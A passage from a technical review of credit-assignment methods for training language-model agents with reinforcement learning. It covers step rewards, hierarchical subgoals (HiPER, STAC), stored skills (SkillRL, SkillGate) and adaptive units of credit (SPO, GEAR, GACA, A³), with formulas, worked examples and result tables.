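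The all-or-nothing reward probably failed because successes were too rare. With four attempts per task and a 4% chance of success on each, about 85% of groups would contain only failures. Pu and colleagues' software agent, which learned from a nearly all-or-nothing reward, started from a 31.3% success rate. The much weaker results with model-written tests also show that partial credit helps only as far as the tests measure the right thing.

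### Using step rewards to find better runs

Poor step rewards can leave the final model worse than before training, as Modecrua and colleagues found. The Kimi team reduced this risk by phasing out its intermediate rewards during training. Liu and colleagues instead keep them away from the final model altogether. RSPO repeats a cycle:

1. It copies the agent and trains the copy on step rewards alone for three updates.
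2. The copy attempts tasks, and the software replaces the step rewards on those runs with final rewards.
3. The original agent trains for three updates on final rewards. Seven eighths of each batch are its own runs, and one eighth are the copy's most successful ones.

Step rewards guide the copy's exploration, but Liu and colleagues use only final rewards to update the agent they keep. This worked with all three algorithms they tried. The table gives success rates without and with RSPO.

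| Algorithm | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.0 → 76.6 | 57.3 → 69.3 | 80.7 → 83.1 | 70.6 → 74.0 |
| GRPO | 69.0 → 74.7 | 65.1 → 70.6 | 78.4 → 80.2 | 68.5 → 75.0 |
| GiGPO | 88.8 → 90.4 | 67.4 → 75.3 | 92.4 → 95.3 | 75.3 → 77.3 |

Several of these gains are within the spread between training runs, but all twelve comparisons show a gain. The copy needs extra training and extra runs, which could explain some of the benefit. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained the copy on final rewards too, using the smaller model and GRPO on WebShop. Success was then 64.1%, about the same as with ordinary GRPO, while RSPO reached 70.6%.

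With GRPO and GiGPO, the copy trains on the sum of the step scores, a single number per run, so finer credit isn't the reason for the improvement. The improvement more likely comes from the copy behaving differently and finding successful runs that the original agent would have missed. Late in training, the agent returned to identical states 623 times in a fixed window, compared with 1,167 for ordinary GRPO.

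When Liu and colleagues trained an agent on the step rewards alone, its success rate rose and then fell, even though the predicted reward kept rising. The step rewards were therefore useful for exploration but harmful as the only training objective.

### Ranking the failures

*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), a report from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on a 35-billion-parameter agent called Agents-A1, describes a more limited use of progress scores. In training for tool use, a language model checks each run against a list of requirements, and the process score is the share of requirements met. This score affects only failed runs:

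A = A_out + 0.5 · A_proc for a failed run

A = A_out for a successful run

A_out is the usual GRPO advantage from the final reward. A_proc compares a failed run's process score with those of the other failed runs in the group. It excludes successful runs because they already meet every requirement, and rewarding them again would count the same achievement twice.

For a group of four runs with one success, the formula gives:

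| Run | Requirements met | A_out | 0.5 · A_proc | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | +1.73 | not used | +1.73 |
| Failure | 75% | −0.58 | +0.61 | +0.03 |
| Failure | 50% | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Failure | 25% | −0.58 | −0.61 | −1.19 |

Training now barely changes the probability of the failed run that came closest to success, and it lowers the probability of the worst run the most. If all four runs failed, A_out would be zero, but the agent could still learn from the ranking. Every step in a run still gets the same credit, so the method adds information about partial success but doesn't identify which step was wrong.

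The Agents-A1 team applied the ranking of failures to 64 hard tasks, many of them near misses. After both imitation learning and reinforcement learning, the model scored 82.5 on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, while the starting model scored 32.5 in the team's own test. But the starting model's official score is 81.2, so most of the apparent gain may come from a difference in test conditions. On VitaBench, another test of tool use, the score rose from 26.0 to 44.2. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* doesn't compare results with and without the ranking, so the ranking's share of either gain is unknown.

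## How is credit assigned to skills that span several steps?

A step reward applies to a single action, but some of an agent's decisions take several steps to carry out. An agent that decides to look for a cup may spend five steps on it, and none of those steps alone shows whether the decision was good.

### Options

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh formally defined such decisions in 1999 and called them options. An option consists of the situations in which it can start, a policy for choosing actions while it lasts, and a rule for ending it. For example, "clean the cup" could start whenever the agent holds a dirty cup and end once the cup is clean.

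Training can treat a whole option as one long step. If an option starts in situation s, lasts k steps and ends in situation s′, the change in the critic's prediction is

δ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) rₖ + γ^k V(s′) − V(s)

where r₁ to rₖ are the rewards along the way. In the cup task, only two more long decisions (clean and place) follow the decision to find a cup, whereas nine more steps follow the first command.

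Credit assignment depends heavily on the rule for ending an option. If every option ends after one step, credit is assigned step by step. If one option lasts the whole run, a single choice again gets all the credit. Some older methods learned when to end an option, and some of these penalized the agent for ending one, to discourage very short options. The older methods also used a fixed set of options, whereas a language model can describe a new aim in words whenever it needs one.

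### Keep, switch and act

HiPER, the method that Peng and colleagues illustrated with the cup task, applies this idea to language-model agents. The prompt includes the agent's current subgoal, and at each step the model writes three things in order:

1. KEEP or SWITCH.
2. The subgoal, copied if the agent keeps it and newly written if it switches.
3. A command for the environment.

In the successful cup run, the agent might switch at steps 1, 6 and 8, writing "find a cup", "clean the cup" and "put the cup in the cabinet", and keep its subgoal at the other seven steps. The probability of everything it decides at one step is

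π(q | s, g_old) · π(g | s)^q · π(a | s, g)

where q is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, g_old is the previous subgoal, g is the current one and a is the command. The exponent removes the middle factor when the agent keeps its subgoal, since copying is not a decision.

Each of the three decisions gets its own advantage and policy ratio. The advantages come from a critic with two outputs. V_plan(s) is the expected reward when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal, and V_act(s, g) is the expected reward when it is pursuing subgoal g.

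For commands, HiPER uses GAE but stops the sum at the end of the subgoal. The change at each step is

δₜ = rₜ + γV_next − V_act(sₜ, g)

V_next is V_act(sₜ₊₁, g) while the subgoal continues and V_plan(sₜ₊₁) at its last step.

HiPER applies the formula for options to each subgoal, using V_plan for the predictions at the subgoal's start and end. It then adds up the changes over this subgoal and all later ones, giving later ones smaller weights, as in GAE.

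The advantage of the keep-or-switch decision is

(q − β) · [V_plan(s) − V_act(s, g_old)]

where β is the probability the agent gave to switching. The bracket compares choosing a new subgoal with continuing the old one.

### How credit crosses between subgoals

The example below applies these formulas to the failed cup run, in which the agent tried to clean the cup at the dining table in step 6. It uses invented predictions, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.

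| Decision | Calculation | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Choose "find a cup" (step 1) | 0.60 − 0.25 | +0.35 |
| Pick up the cup (step 5) | 0.60 − 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Switch subgoal (step 6) | (1 − 0.7) × (0.60 − 0.20) | +0.12 |
| Choose "clean the cup" (step 6) | 0.02 − 0.60 | −0.58 |
| Try to clean it at the table (step 6) | 0.05 − 0.60 | −0.55 |

Picking up the cup is the last step of its subgoal, so its credit depends on V_plan at the start of the next one, here 0.60. Through this value, a command gets credit for leaving the agent well placed for the next subgoal, whatever happens afterwards. With λ = 1, ordinary GAE gave picking up the cup −0.5 because the run failed, but HiPER gives it +0.1 because its sum stops at the end of the subgoal.

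The choice of subgoal is less protected from mistakes made elsewhere in the run. "Clean the cup" was the right thing to do next, but it gets −0.58 because the agent carried it out badly. Such errors average out only over many runs. Peng and colleagues set λ to 0.95 for subgoals as well as for commands, so later failures also count against earlier subgoals. With that setting, "find a cup" would get about −0.22 in this run instead of +0.35.

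### What the theorems guarantee

Peng and colleagues prove that HiPER's average update points in the right direction if λ is 1 at both levels and both of the critic's outputs are exact. Otherwise, the error has two parts, one from setting λ below 1 and one from the critic's mistakes.

HiPER's condition on the critic is stricter than that of ordinary GAE, which tolerates an inaccurate critic when λ = 1. HiPER uses V_plan at the end of every subgoal, whatever the value of λ. If V_plan is too high when the agent is holding the cup, picking up the cup gets too much credit in every run.

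In return, the credit for commands is less noisy. Its variance is never higher than that of ordinary GAE, according to a second theorem that assumes the same policy, exact critics and λ = 1 throughout. Part of the reduction comes from stopping the calculation at the end of the subgoal. If 60% of the runs in which the agent picks up the cup go on to succeed, ordinary GAE gives the action +0.5 in the successful runs and −0.5 in the rest, while HiPER gives it +0.1 every time. The variance also falls because V_act takes the subgoal into account, which helps if the subgoal provides information about the likely outcome that the situation alone does not.

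The theorem doesn't cover the credit for subgoals. It also compares HiPER with ordinary GAE only at λ = 1, the noisiest setting.

### How much of the gain comes from the credit?

With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER succeeded on 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop tasks. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from shared states, scored 90.8% and 75.2%. HiPER's lead was larger on ALFWorld tasks that require putting away two objects, where it scored 95.5% and GiGPO scored 79.2%. It also learned faster, passing 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 updates, compared with about 140 for PPO and GRPO. The critic's additional output increased memory use by only about 0.8% over PPO.

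HiPER's agents, however, used a different prompt from the others. Peng and colleagues therefore retrained the other methods with the same keep-or-switch format, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld:

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Plan-and-execute prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | not tested | 95.3% |

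The subgoal prompt accounts for about half of HiPER's 27-point lead over ordinary PPO and about half of its lead over GiGPO. The prompt made the untrained model worse and didn't help GRPO, so writing down a subgoal helps only if the agent learns to use it.

HiPER's remaining lead depends on a penalty as well as on the credit formulas. HiPER subtracts this penalty from the reward at every step where the agent keeps its subgoal, to stop it from committing to one subgoal for the whole run. The best penalty was 0.3, compared with a reward of 10 for success. Without the penalty, HiPER's success rate fell from 95.3% to 76.6%, below PPO with the same prompt. Penalties between 0.1 and 0.5 kept it above 90%.

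With a penalty of 0.3, an agent that keeps its subgoal at seven of ten steps loses 2.1, about a fifth of the reward for success. It could avoid this loss by switching subgoals at every step. The penalty may also encourage shorter runs. Because the penalty is a step reward, HiPER's best results don't come from the final reward alone.

### Subgoals that last one step

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined how long HiPER's subgoals last. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller and newer model than Peng and colleagues used, and set the penalty for keeping a subgoal to zero. By the end of training, at 55% of all steps on ALFWorld and 60% on WebShop, the agent replaced a subgoal that had lasted only one step. The average subgoal on ALFWorld lasted 1.7 steps.

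A subgoal that lasts one step does little more than describe the next command. HiPER still reached 83.3% on ALFWorld in these experiments, compared with 59.1% for GiGPO. Most of that lead probably doesn't come from assigning credit to multi-step skills, since the agent rarely had any. In one of the three HiPER training runs, only 1.6% of the final model's outputs contained a readable keep-or-switch decision, but the agent succeeded on 81% of tasks.

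Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues' remedy, STAC, changes only the advantage of the keep-or-switch decision:

new advantage = HiPER's advantage − 0.1 · (switched too early) − 0.1 · (kept too long)

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if not. "Too early" means replacing a subgoal that has lasted one step, and "too long" means keeping one that has lasted at least eight steps. This penalty doesn't change the rewards or the critic, so it doesn't spread to the credit for earlier commands, whereas HiPER's own penalty can.

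The limit of eight steps comes from dividing a run's 50 steps by 5.6, the average number of subgoals in a solved ALFWorld task, which gives about nine steps per subgoal. The limit is a rough guide, because an agent may reasonably spend more than eight steps looking for a cup.

STAC raised success with both models. These figures are averages over three training runs, taking the best checkpoint of each:

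| Model and task | HiPER | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, ALFWorld | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, WebShop | 61.4% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ALFWorld | 28.6% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WebShop | 1.8% | 17.6% |

With Qwen3-0.6B on ALFWorld, the share of steps that ended a one-step subgoal fell from 55% to 7%, and the average subgoal grew to four steps. Success on tasks with two objects rose from 23% to 81%, although HiPER's results on these tasks varied widely between training runs.

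Most of the improvement came from the penalty for switching subgoals too early, which on its own raised ALFWorld success to 89.2%. The penalty for keeping a subgoal too long raised it only to 84.1% on its own, a gain well within noise. Quadrupling both penalties cut early switching to 2% of steps but lowered success to 87.5%, so longer subgoals weren't always better.

The comparison may overstate STAC's advantage, because HiPER ran without the penalty that Peng and colleagues found very helpful. The penalty might not have helped here, though, because it encourages switching and these agents already switched too often. Peng and colleagues saw the opposite tendency, so the right correction may depend on the model. STAC's gain over HiPER was smaller, about four points, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Peng and colleagues used.

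### Rewarding the subgoal itself

HiPER's commands and subgoals both depend on the final reward, so a badly executed subgoal looks like a bad choice until results are averaged over enough runs. One way to separate the choice of subgoal from its execution is to give execution its own reward. *Divide and Conquer* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a planner that writes sub-tasks and a controller that carries them out. For each sub-task, the planner receives the sum of the environment's rewards over the steps it takes. The controller receives 1 if it completes the sub-task, even a useless one, and 0 otherwise.

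In the failed cup run, the controller would therefore earn a reward for finding the cup and another for cleaning it, while the planner would earn nothing. This requires a reliable way to check whether each sub-task is complete. Hu and colleagues use the environment's observations, which show, for example, whether the agent has reached the kitchen.

Their method, GLIDER, learns from recorded runs instead of new ones. After an initial stage of imitation, it trains both levels to repeat the recorded choices, giving each choice a weight of

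exp[(Q − V) / λ]

where λ sets how sharply the weights differ (it is unrelated to the λ in GAE). A choice that did better than expected counts for more, and a bad one counts for little but never becomes a negative example. One model plays both roles, with a prompt that specifies which.

HiMAC, a method that Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues summarize, instead trains the two levels in turn. It improves the planning while the executor stays fixed, then improves the executor under a fixed plan, so any change in results, apart from chance, comes from the level being trained.

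A reward for completing a sub-task still covers several steps. *Skill-Latent Rewards* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2026) also rewards progress within a subgoal. Its method, SKILL-LR, trains a small agent in a grid world, not a language-model agent. In one task, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. A language model proposes the subgoals and writes a reward function that depends on the active subgoal, which a vision-language model identifies from an image. Another network predicts the total reward for the run, and each step's reward is the change in that prediction.

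Moving towards the key can earn credit while the agent needs the key, but not after the door is open. SKILL-LR reached near-perfect success sooner than a version whose rewards ignored the active subgoal. Training on the final reward alone was much slower but eventually caught up, and in some cases its final return was about 5% higher.

The three subgoals listed above worked better than a list of five that also included walking to the key and walking to the door. Finer subgoals give more frequent feedback, but the agent has more boundaries between subgoals to get right.

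### Stored skills: who is to blame?

Unlike a subgoal, which exists only during a run, a stored skill is a written procedure that an agent can retrieve and follow in many runs. A failure can therefore come from the skill itself or from the agent's use of it. If an agent fails to clean a cup after reading a stored skill, the skill may have left out the walk to the sink. Alternatively, the agent may have chosen a skill for heating objects, or read the right instructions and ignored them.

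The final reward is 0 whether the skill is flawed, the agent chooses the wrong skill, or the agent fails to carry out the right one. The first failure calls for rewriting the skill, the second for training the agent's choice of skill, and the third for training its execution. The third failure is not rare. *From Relevance to Execution Utility* (2026) notes that tests on the SRA-Bench benchmark show agents may fail to load or correctly use even a skill known to suit the task.

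Skills and execution are also hard to separate in principle. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) compared matched runs with and without skills, and attributed 65.7% of the benefit to keeping the agent to a reliable procedure and only 4.5% to supplying facts. A good skill mostly works by improving execution, so some of the credit belongs to both the skill and the execution.

### One reward for the whole run

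*SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewards the whole run rather than dividing credit among skills. OpenAI's o3 model reads successful and failed runs and writes short skills, each with a name, a principle and a note on when to apply it. General skills always appear in the agent's prompt, and the software adds up to six others that match the task description. The agent first learns by imitation, then trains with ordinary GRPO on a final reward of 0 or 1.

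GRPO can't assign credit to the skills in this set-up. The software retrieves them before the agent starts its eight runs at a task, so all eight runs have the same skills in the prompt. Subtracting the group's average reward then removes whatever the skills contributed.

A separate process improves the library. Whenever the success rate for a type of task is too low, o3 reads a selection of failed runs and adds or revises skills. Its reading of these failures is the only evidence against any particular skill. The library grew from 55 skills to 100 during training.

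With a 7-billion-parameter model, SkillRL reached 89.9% on ALFWorld and 72.7% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. Xia and colleagues attribute the ALFWorld gain directly to the skills, but their agent had also learned from o3's demonstrations, which the GRPO agent had not. Without that imitation stage, SkillRL scored 65.2%, below GRPO. With a fixed skill library, it scored 84.4%, so revising the library during training added 5.5 points.

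### Running the task without the skill

A more direct test of a skill is to run the same task without it. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) compared agents with and without skills in nearly 6,000 runs of office tasks. They counted both the tasks that agents solved only with skills (rescued) and those they solved only without them (broken). The best skills differed from the others mainly in breaking fewer tasks, not in rescuing more. An average doesn't show this difference, because a skill that rescues ten tasks and breaks eight has the same net effect as one that rescues two and breaks none. Rewriting the first skill, however, could improve results much more.

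*SkillBrew* (2026) tests one skill at a time by repeating a run with that skill removed and everything else unchanged. A language model then looks at the cases where the outcome changed and decides whether to keep, rewrite or remove the skill.

A single pair of runs, one with a skill and one without it, is weak evidence of whether the skill helps. If the skill has no effect and the agent succeeds half the time, the skill will appear to help in a quarter of pairs and to hurt in another quarter. The comparison also fails when two skills give the same advice, because removing either one alone changes nothing and both look useless.

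*UCOB* (2026) makes the comparison during training. It collects some runs with skills and some without, compares their results from shared states, and trains the agent to imitate whichever did better. It also uses the comparison to update the skill library. This avoids rerunning every task, but it works only where runs with and without skills reach the same state.

*MASkills* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second run with a judgement by GPT-5.1. The system is a team of agents whose models stay fixed while their skill libraries change. GPT-5.1 reads each transcript and, for every skill an agent used, assesses how the result would have differed without it. It also assesses each agent to cover whatever the skills don't explain. If failures keep appearing in these agent assessments, the system writes a new skill. Otherwise it combines the assessments from many runs and edits, merges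 or deletes existing skills.

The system doesn't check these imagined comparisons against a real run, but it does test each changed library on separate tasks and restores the old version if performance drops by more than a small margin. On GAIA, a set of practical questions for AI assistants, the full system scored 23.3%. Removing this test lowered the score to 13.5%, a larger drop than removing skill-level credit, which lowered it to 17.1%.

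### Crediting the choice

The methods above evaluate the skill itself. *SkillGate* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the right skill is known during training and studies whether the agent learns to pick it. The agent sees the names and one-line descriptions of 16 skills: one written for the task and verified to solve it, five that are misleading, and ten from a public library. It may open any number of them.

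In 12,800 runs from ordinary outcome-only training, the tokens that named the right skill made up a median of 0.14% of a run's tokens. About two fifths of these tokens received a negative advantage because the agent chose the right skill but then failed the task. Yet on the same tasks, runs that opened the right skill succeeded 11.2 percentage points more often.

These wrong signs average out over enough runs, as in the cup task, but the signal is small and noisy, especially in longer runs.

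SkillGate gives the choice its own credit. An attempt to open a skill scores u = 1 if it opens the right one and the agent opens no others during the run, and u = 0 otherwise. The advantage is u minus the average over all such attempts in the group. Only the tokens of the skill's name receive this advantage, and the final reward applies to everything outside the command that opens the skill. For a group of four runs with one success:

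| Run | Outcome-only credit for the choice | SkillGate credit for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Right skill, task succeeds | +1.73 | +0.6 |
| Right skill, task fails | −0.58 | +0.6 |
| Wrong skill, task fails | −0.58 | −0.4 |
| Right skill and one other, task fails | −0.58 | −0.4 for each |

Outcome-only training gives the second and third runs the same credit for opposite choices, while SkillGate credits them differently. The last row shows a drawback of SkillGate's strict rule, under which opening the right skill counts against the agent if it also opens another. Without that rule, an agent could earn credit by opening every skill.

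SkillGate also rescales the credit for choices so that its total weight no longer depends on the number of tokens used to name a skill. On five sets of agent tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model improved from 40.8% to 53.2%, compared with 47.0% after the same amount of outcome-only training. The agent opened misleading skills about a third as often. Each result comes from a single training run.

Part of SkillGate's advantage comes from the additional information about which skill is right, but not all of it. Two other methods used the same information, one by imitating correct choices and one by learning to prefer them, and both did worse. However, SkillGate can't detect a bad skill. If the designated skill's instructions were wrong, training would still encourage the agent to open it.

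*Skill1* (2026) doesn't need a designated skill. One model searches the library, uses what it finds and writes new skills, with separate rewards for these jobs. A search gets a higher reward if it finds skills that have been useful in the past, and a new skill gets little reward if it resembles an existing one. By the 85th update, the utility score of the best skill for a task had reached 0.91 on average, about 0.10 higher than in versions without one of these two rewards.

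A skill's success record also depends on the agent that used it. As the agent improves, its runs succeed more often, so even an unchanged skill may seem to become more useful. The survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) raises this problem for methods that judge skills by task success. Testing the new model with the old skill library would help to show how much of a rise in score comes from the model and how much from better skills.

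## Can the unit of credit be chosen during training?

Most of the methods so far fix the unit of credit before training begins, but different parts of a run may need different units. In the successful cup run, picking up the cup matters by itself. Walking to the sink and cleaning the cup matter only together, because the walk achieves nothing unless the cleaning follows. Opening the empty drawer only uses up a step.

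HiPER already lets the agent mark where its subgoals begin, and ECPO's variance gate adjusts the weight given to a step's own credit. Other methods base such choices on the probabilities the model assigns to its own words or on the form of its commands.

### Cutting where the model hesitates

*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) chooses the unit of credit during training for maths problems that the model answers without interruption. The method, SPO, finds cutpoints, which are tokens that had a probability below some threshold when the model wrote them, so the model could easily have written something else. It then divides the answer into segments with the same number of cutpoints, five in the main experiment. A long stretch of routine algebra may therefore form one segment, while a few sentences with many cutpoints may form several.

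To value a segment, SPO has the model write nine new continuations from the segment's start and nine from its end. If three of the continuations from the start reach the right answer and six from the end do, the segment's advantage is 6/9 − 3/9, or +0.33. SPO applies this advantage only to the segment's low-probability tokens and leaves the others out of the update.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a 1.1-billion-parameter model reached 56.7% with SPO and 45.7% with GRPO. Using segments but updating every token gave 55.0%, and GRPO updating only the low-probability tokens gave 53.6%, so each change alone produced most of the gain.

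Segments with two cutpoints did slightly better than segments with five, and segments with 100 did much worse. Dividing solutions by cutpoints also worked better than dividing them at line breaks or into equal lengths. For longer solutions, Guo and colleagues cut every 30 tokens instead, because equal lengths let them reuse the continuations for training. This version beat GRPO on competition problems by 11.6 points when answers were limited to about 2,000 tokens, but by only 0.8 points when the limit was about 32,000. Finer credit seems mainly to have taught the model to reach its answers in fewer tokens.

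### A copy that knows the answer

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, avoid the extra continuations. They give a copy of the agent the correct answer in its prompt, then compare how likely the agent and the copy find each token that the agent wrote:

dₜ = log π(aₜ | sₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ, answer)

A large divergence dₜ means the copy would probably have written something else. If seeing the answer made the copy act as the agent does in its successful runs, dₜ would be minus the logarithm of the hindsight ratio, or log(V/Q). An action that cut the chance of success from 60% to 5% would have a divergence of log 12, about 2.5, regardless of how confident the agent was.

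GEAR rescales the divergences in each run to lie between 0 and 1, and then finds its units as follows:

1. A segment opens at a token whose divergence exceeds 0.1.
2. It closes at the first later token whose entropy, the model's uncertainty about what to write there, is more than 1.5 times the entropy at the opening token.
3. All tokens in the segment take the opening token's divergence. Tokens outside any segment keep their own.
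4. GEAR multiplies the run's GRPO advantage by 1.1 − 0.2d if the advantage is positive and by 0.9 + 0.2d if it is negative.

Tokens share a value because the divergence tends to spike at the first word of a departure, often "So" or "But", and then fall. The words that follow may contain the actual mistake, but the copy gives them high probability once the opening is in its context.

Suppose the token "But" opens a segment in a failed run and has a divergence of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.8. The segment continues until a token's entropy exceeds 1.2. If the run's advantage is −0.58, every token in the segment gets −0.59, and a token outside it with no divergence gets −0.52. In a successful run with an advantage of +1.73, the tokens in the segment would get +1.70 and the token outside it would get +1.90.

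These are small changes. With the default settings, GEAR never moves credit more than 10% from GRPO's value, so in the failed cup run it could not give picking up the cup a positive credit. The reported gains are much larger than this might suggest:

| Task | 4 billion parameters, GRPO → GEAR | 8 billion parameters, GRPO → GEAR |
|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox (several tool calls) | 34.6 → 42.3 | 38.3 → 53.7 |
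| ACEBench (whole task correct) | 31.2 → 36.3 | 31.3 → 37.5 |
| BFCL | 91.9 → 94.1 | 92.0 → 93.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 43.1 → 50.3 | 46.5 → 51.4 |

On a maths test with the smaller model, GEAR scored 73.9%, compared with 68.3% when each token kept its own weight, 68.2% when a new segment began at every tool call, and 67.6% for GRPO. The tool-call result may be only weak evidence against the step as a unit, because that variant gave a whole step the divergence of its first token, which may be a poor guide to the rest.

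With GEAR, researchers choose a threshold instead of a unit. Raising the opening threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the score to 69.3%, erasing about three quarters of the gain over GRPO. GEAR also needs a known correct answer, which many open-ended tasks don't have.

### Mixing two units

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which draws no boundaries. It keeps two existing credits for each step, GRPO's comparison of whole runs and GiGPO's comparison from shared states, and decides how much each should count:

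A = (1 − λ) · A_run + λ · A_step

λ = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1)

The score c measures how unlikely the step's text was under the model that wrote it. It is the average of −log π over the step's tokens, divided by the average for the whole run. A typical step has c = 1 and λ = 0.75, and a step with c = 2 uses only the step-level credit.

For example, suppose a step in a failed run has a run-level credit of −0.58 and a step-level credit of +0.80. With c = 0.4, λ is 0.6 and the step's combined credit is +0.25. With c = 1.6, λ is 0.9 and the combined credit is +0.66.

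Varying λ makes sense only if the better of the two credits varies with c. Among steps with a given score, let M_run and M_step be the mean squared errors of the two credits, and let χ be the mean product of their errors. The weight with the smallest expected error is

λ* = (M_run − χ) / (M_run + M_step − 2χ)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the errors are unrelated and M_run is three times M_step, λ* is 0.75. An adaptive weight beats the best fixed one if it stays closer to λ* on average, counting most the steps on which the two credits disagree.

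λ* rises with surprise only if three conditions hold. The surprise must come from uncertainty about which command to give, not just about how to word the reasoning. Different commands must have different chances of success. And step-level credit must not become noisier where surprise is high. This last condition is doubtful, because spreading eight runs over more commands leaves fewer runs for each.

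The paper tested GACA against fixed weights on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Weight on step-level credit | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 (run-level credit only) | 85.9% |
| 0.5 | 93.1% |
| 0.75 | 92.4% |
| 1 (step-level credit only) | 84.6% |
| GACA | 96.9% |
| GACA's scores shuffled within each run | 88.5% |

The last row uses the same weights as GACA but assigns them to random steps of the same run. The drop of 8.3 points suggests that it matters which step gets which weight. However, the shuffled weights also scored 3.9 points below a fixed weight of 0.75, even though GACA's weights average 0.75 and mostly lie between 0.62 and 0.90. Such mild random variation should not lower the score that much. Each figure averages three tests of one trained model, so differences between training runs may explain part of both gaps.

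GACA's 96.9% is also its best result in 300 updates. After 150 updates, the number GiGPO used, GACA scored 92.2%, compared with 86.7% for GiGPO. On WebShop, GACA reached 81.0% with this model and 83.6% with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 67.4% and 75.2% for GiGPO.

A separate check compared a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring step from each of 32 runs. Two fresh responses gave different commands 17.9% of the time at the higher-scoring steps and 10.4% at the lower-scoring ones, which gives the first condition some support. The check did not support the second condition. The variation in value between commands was 0.17 at the higher-scoring steps and 0.25 at the lower-scoring ones, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true difference could go in either direction. The test was weak because all eight sampled responses gave the same command at 47 of the 64 steps.

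The score may also be a poor measure of uncertainty. If a model gives one token a probability of 99% and sampling picks an alternative with a probability of 1%, the surprise is 4.6 although the entropy is only 0.06. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) found entropy more suitable than surprise for weighting individual tokens in maths training. GACA averages over a whole step, which dilutes such accidents, but most of the tokens in a step are reasoning, and the uncertainty of reasoning tokens was a poor guide in He, Zhu and colleagues' Sokoban experiment.

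### Confident and fatal

SPO and GACA treat uncertainty as a sign of importance, which fails when the agent is sure of a bad decision. Suppose the agent in the failed cup run assigns 99% probability to cleaning the cup at the dining table. SPO would place no cutpoint there and leave those tokens out of the update. GACA would give the step a low score, so the step would receive more of the same run-level penalty that the sensible steps receive.

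GEAR could detect the mistake if its copy favored the correct action, but the final answer may not be enough to work out where to wash a cup. The segment would also be very short, because when the opening token's entropy is close to zero, almost any later token's entropy is more than 1.5 times as high.

Part of this problem affects every method that compares sampled runs. If the agent makes the same choice 99% of the time in some situation, only about 8% of groups of eight runs will include an alternative. When a run with an alternative succeeds, SPO and GACA both put extra emphasis on that improbable choice. Uncertainty is therefore more useful for finding rare choices that succeed than for finding mistakes the agent makes consistently.

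*ACPO* (Xie, You and colleagues, 2026) compared correct and incorrect solutions to the same competition maths problems to see where uncertainty appears in failures, marking the first real error in each incorrect solution. Entropy was similar in both up to the error, then rose in the incorrect solutions. A penalty on uncertain tokens would therefore have fallen mostly on the confusion after the mistake instead of on the mistake itself.

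The method therefore reverses the weighting for failures. For a token that was the model's first choice, with probability p, the weight is roughly proportional to 1 − p in successful answers and to p in failed ones. This would penalize the premature attempt to clean the cup, but also every confident, sensible step in the same run, such as opening the cabinet.

### Units from the structure of commands

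Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, assign credit using the structure of commands rather than the model's uncertainty. They train agents that type commands into an operating system's shell, where two runs rarely reach identical states. Because commands have a grammar, software can break each one into parts and count the edits needed to turn one into another. By this measure, two commands that search a folder and count the matches are similar even if they search different folders.

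A³ groups runs of the same task whose last one, two or three commands are similar, so the unit of credit can be a single command or a short sequence. It then adds three credits: a comparison of whole runs, a comparison of runs with similar commands, and the average result of a branch minus the average result of the situation it started from.

Suppose four runs have similar histories. Two then search the files, and one of these succeeds. The other two edit a file at once and fail. Before rescaling, and ignoring later steps, the last two credits are:

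| Run | Against runs with similar commands | Branch against situation |
|---|---|---|
| Search, succeeds | +1 | +0.25 |
| Search, fails | −1 | +0.25 |
| Edit, fails (two runs) | 0 | −0.25 |

Only the last column gives credit for the decision to search. The middle column compares runs that made the same kind of choice, so it can credit details that the grouping leaves out, such as which folder the agent searched. However, luck later in the run also affects it. Both columns helped. On tasks with text answers, the success rate fell from 44.5% to 38.2% without the first of these credits and to 42.5% without the second. On file-editing tasks, it fell from 38.1% to 32.9% and 30.6%, respectively.

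With a 14-billion-parameter model, A³ solved 46.5% of the text-answer tasks in Su and Wen's own ShellOps benchmark, compared with 25.5% for GSPO and 24.0% for GiGPO. On file edits it reached 26.5%, more than twice the score of either other method. The advantage disappeared on a harder set, where A³ solved 22.9% to 25.9%, depending on the step limit, and GiGPO solved 25.7% to 27.1%. A³ led on that set only with an additional tool that selects which files to show the agent at the start.

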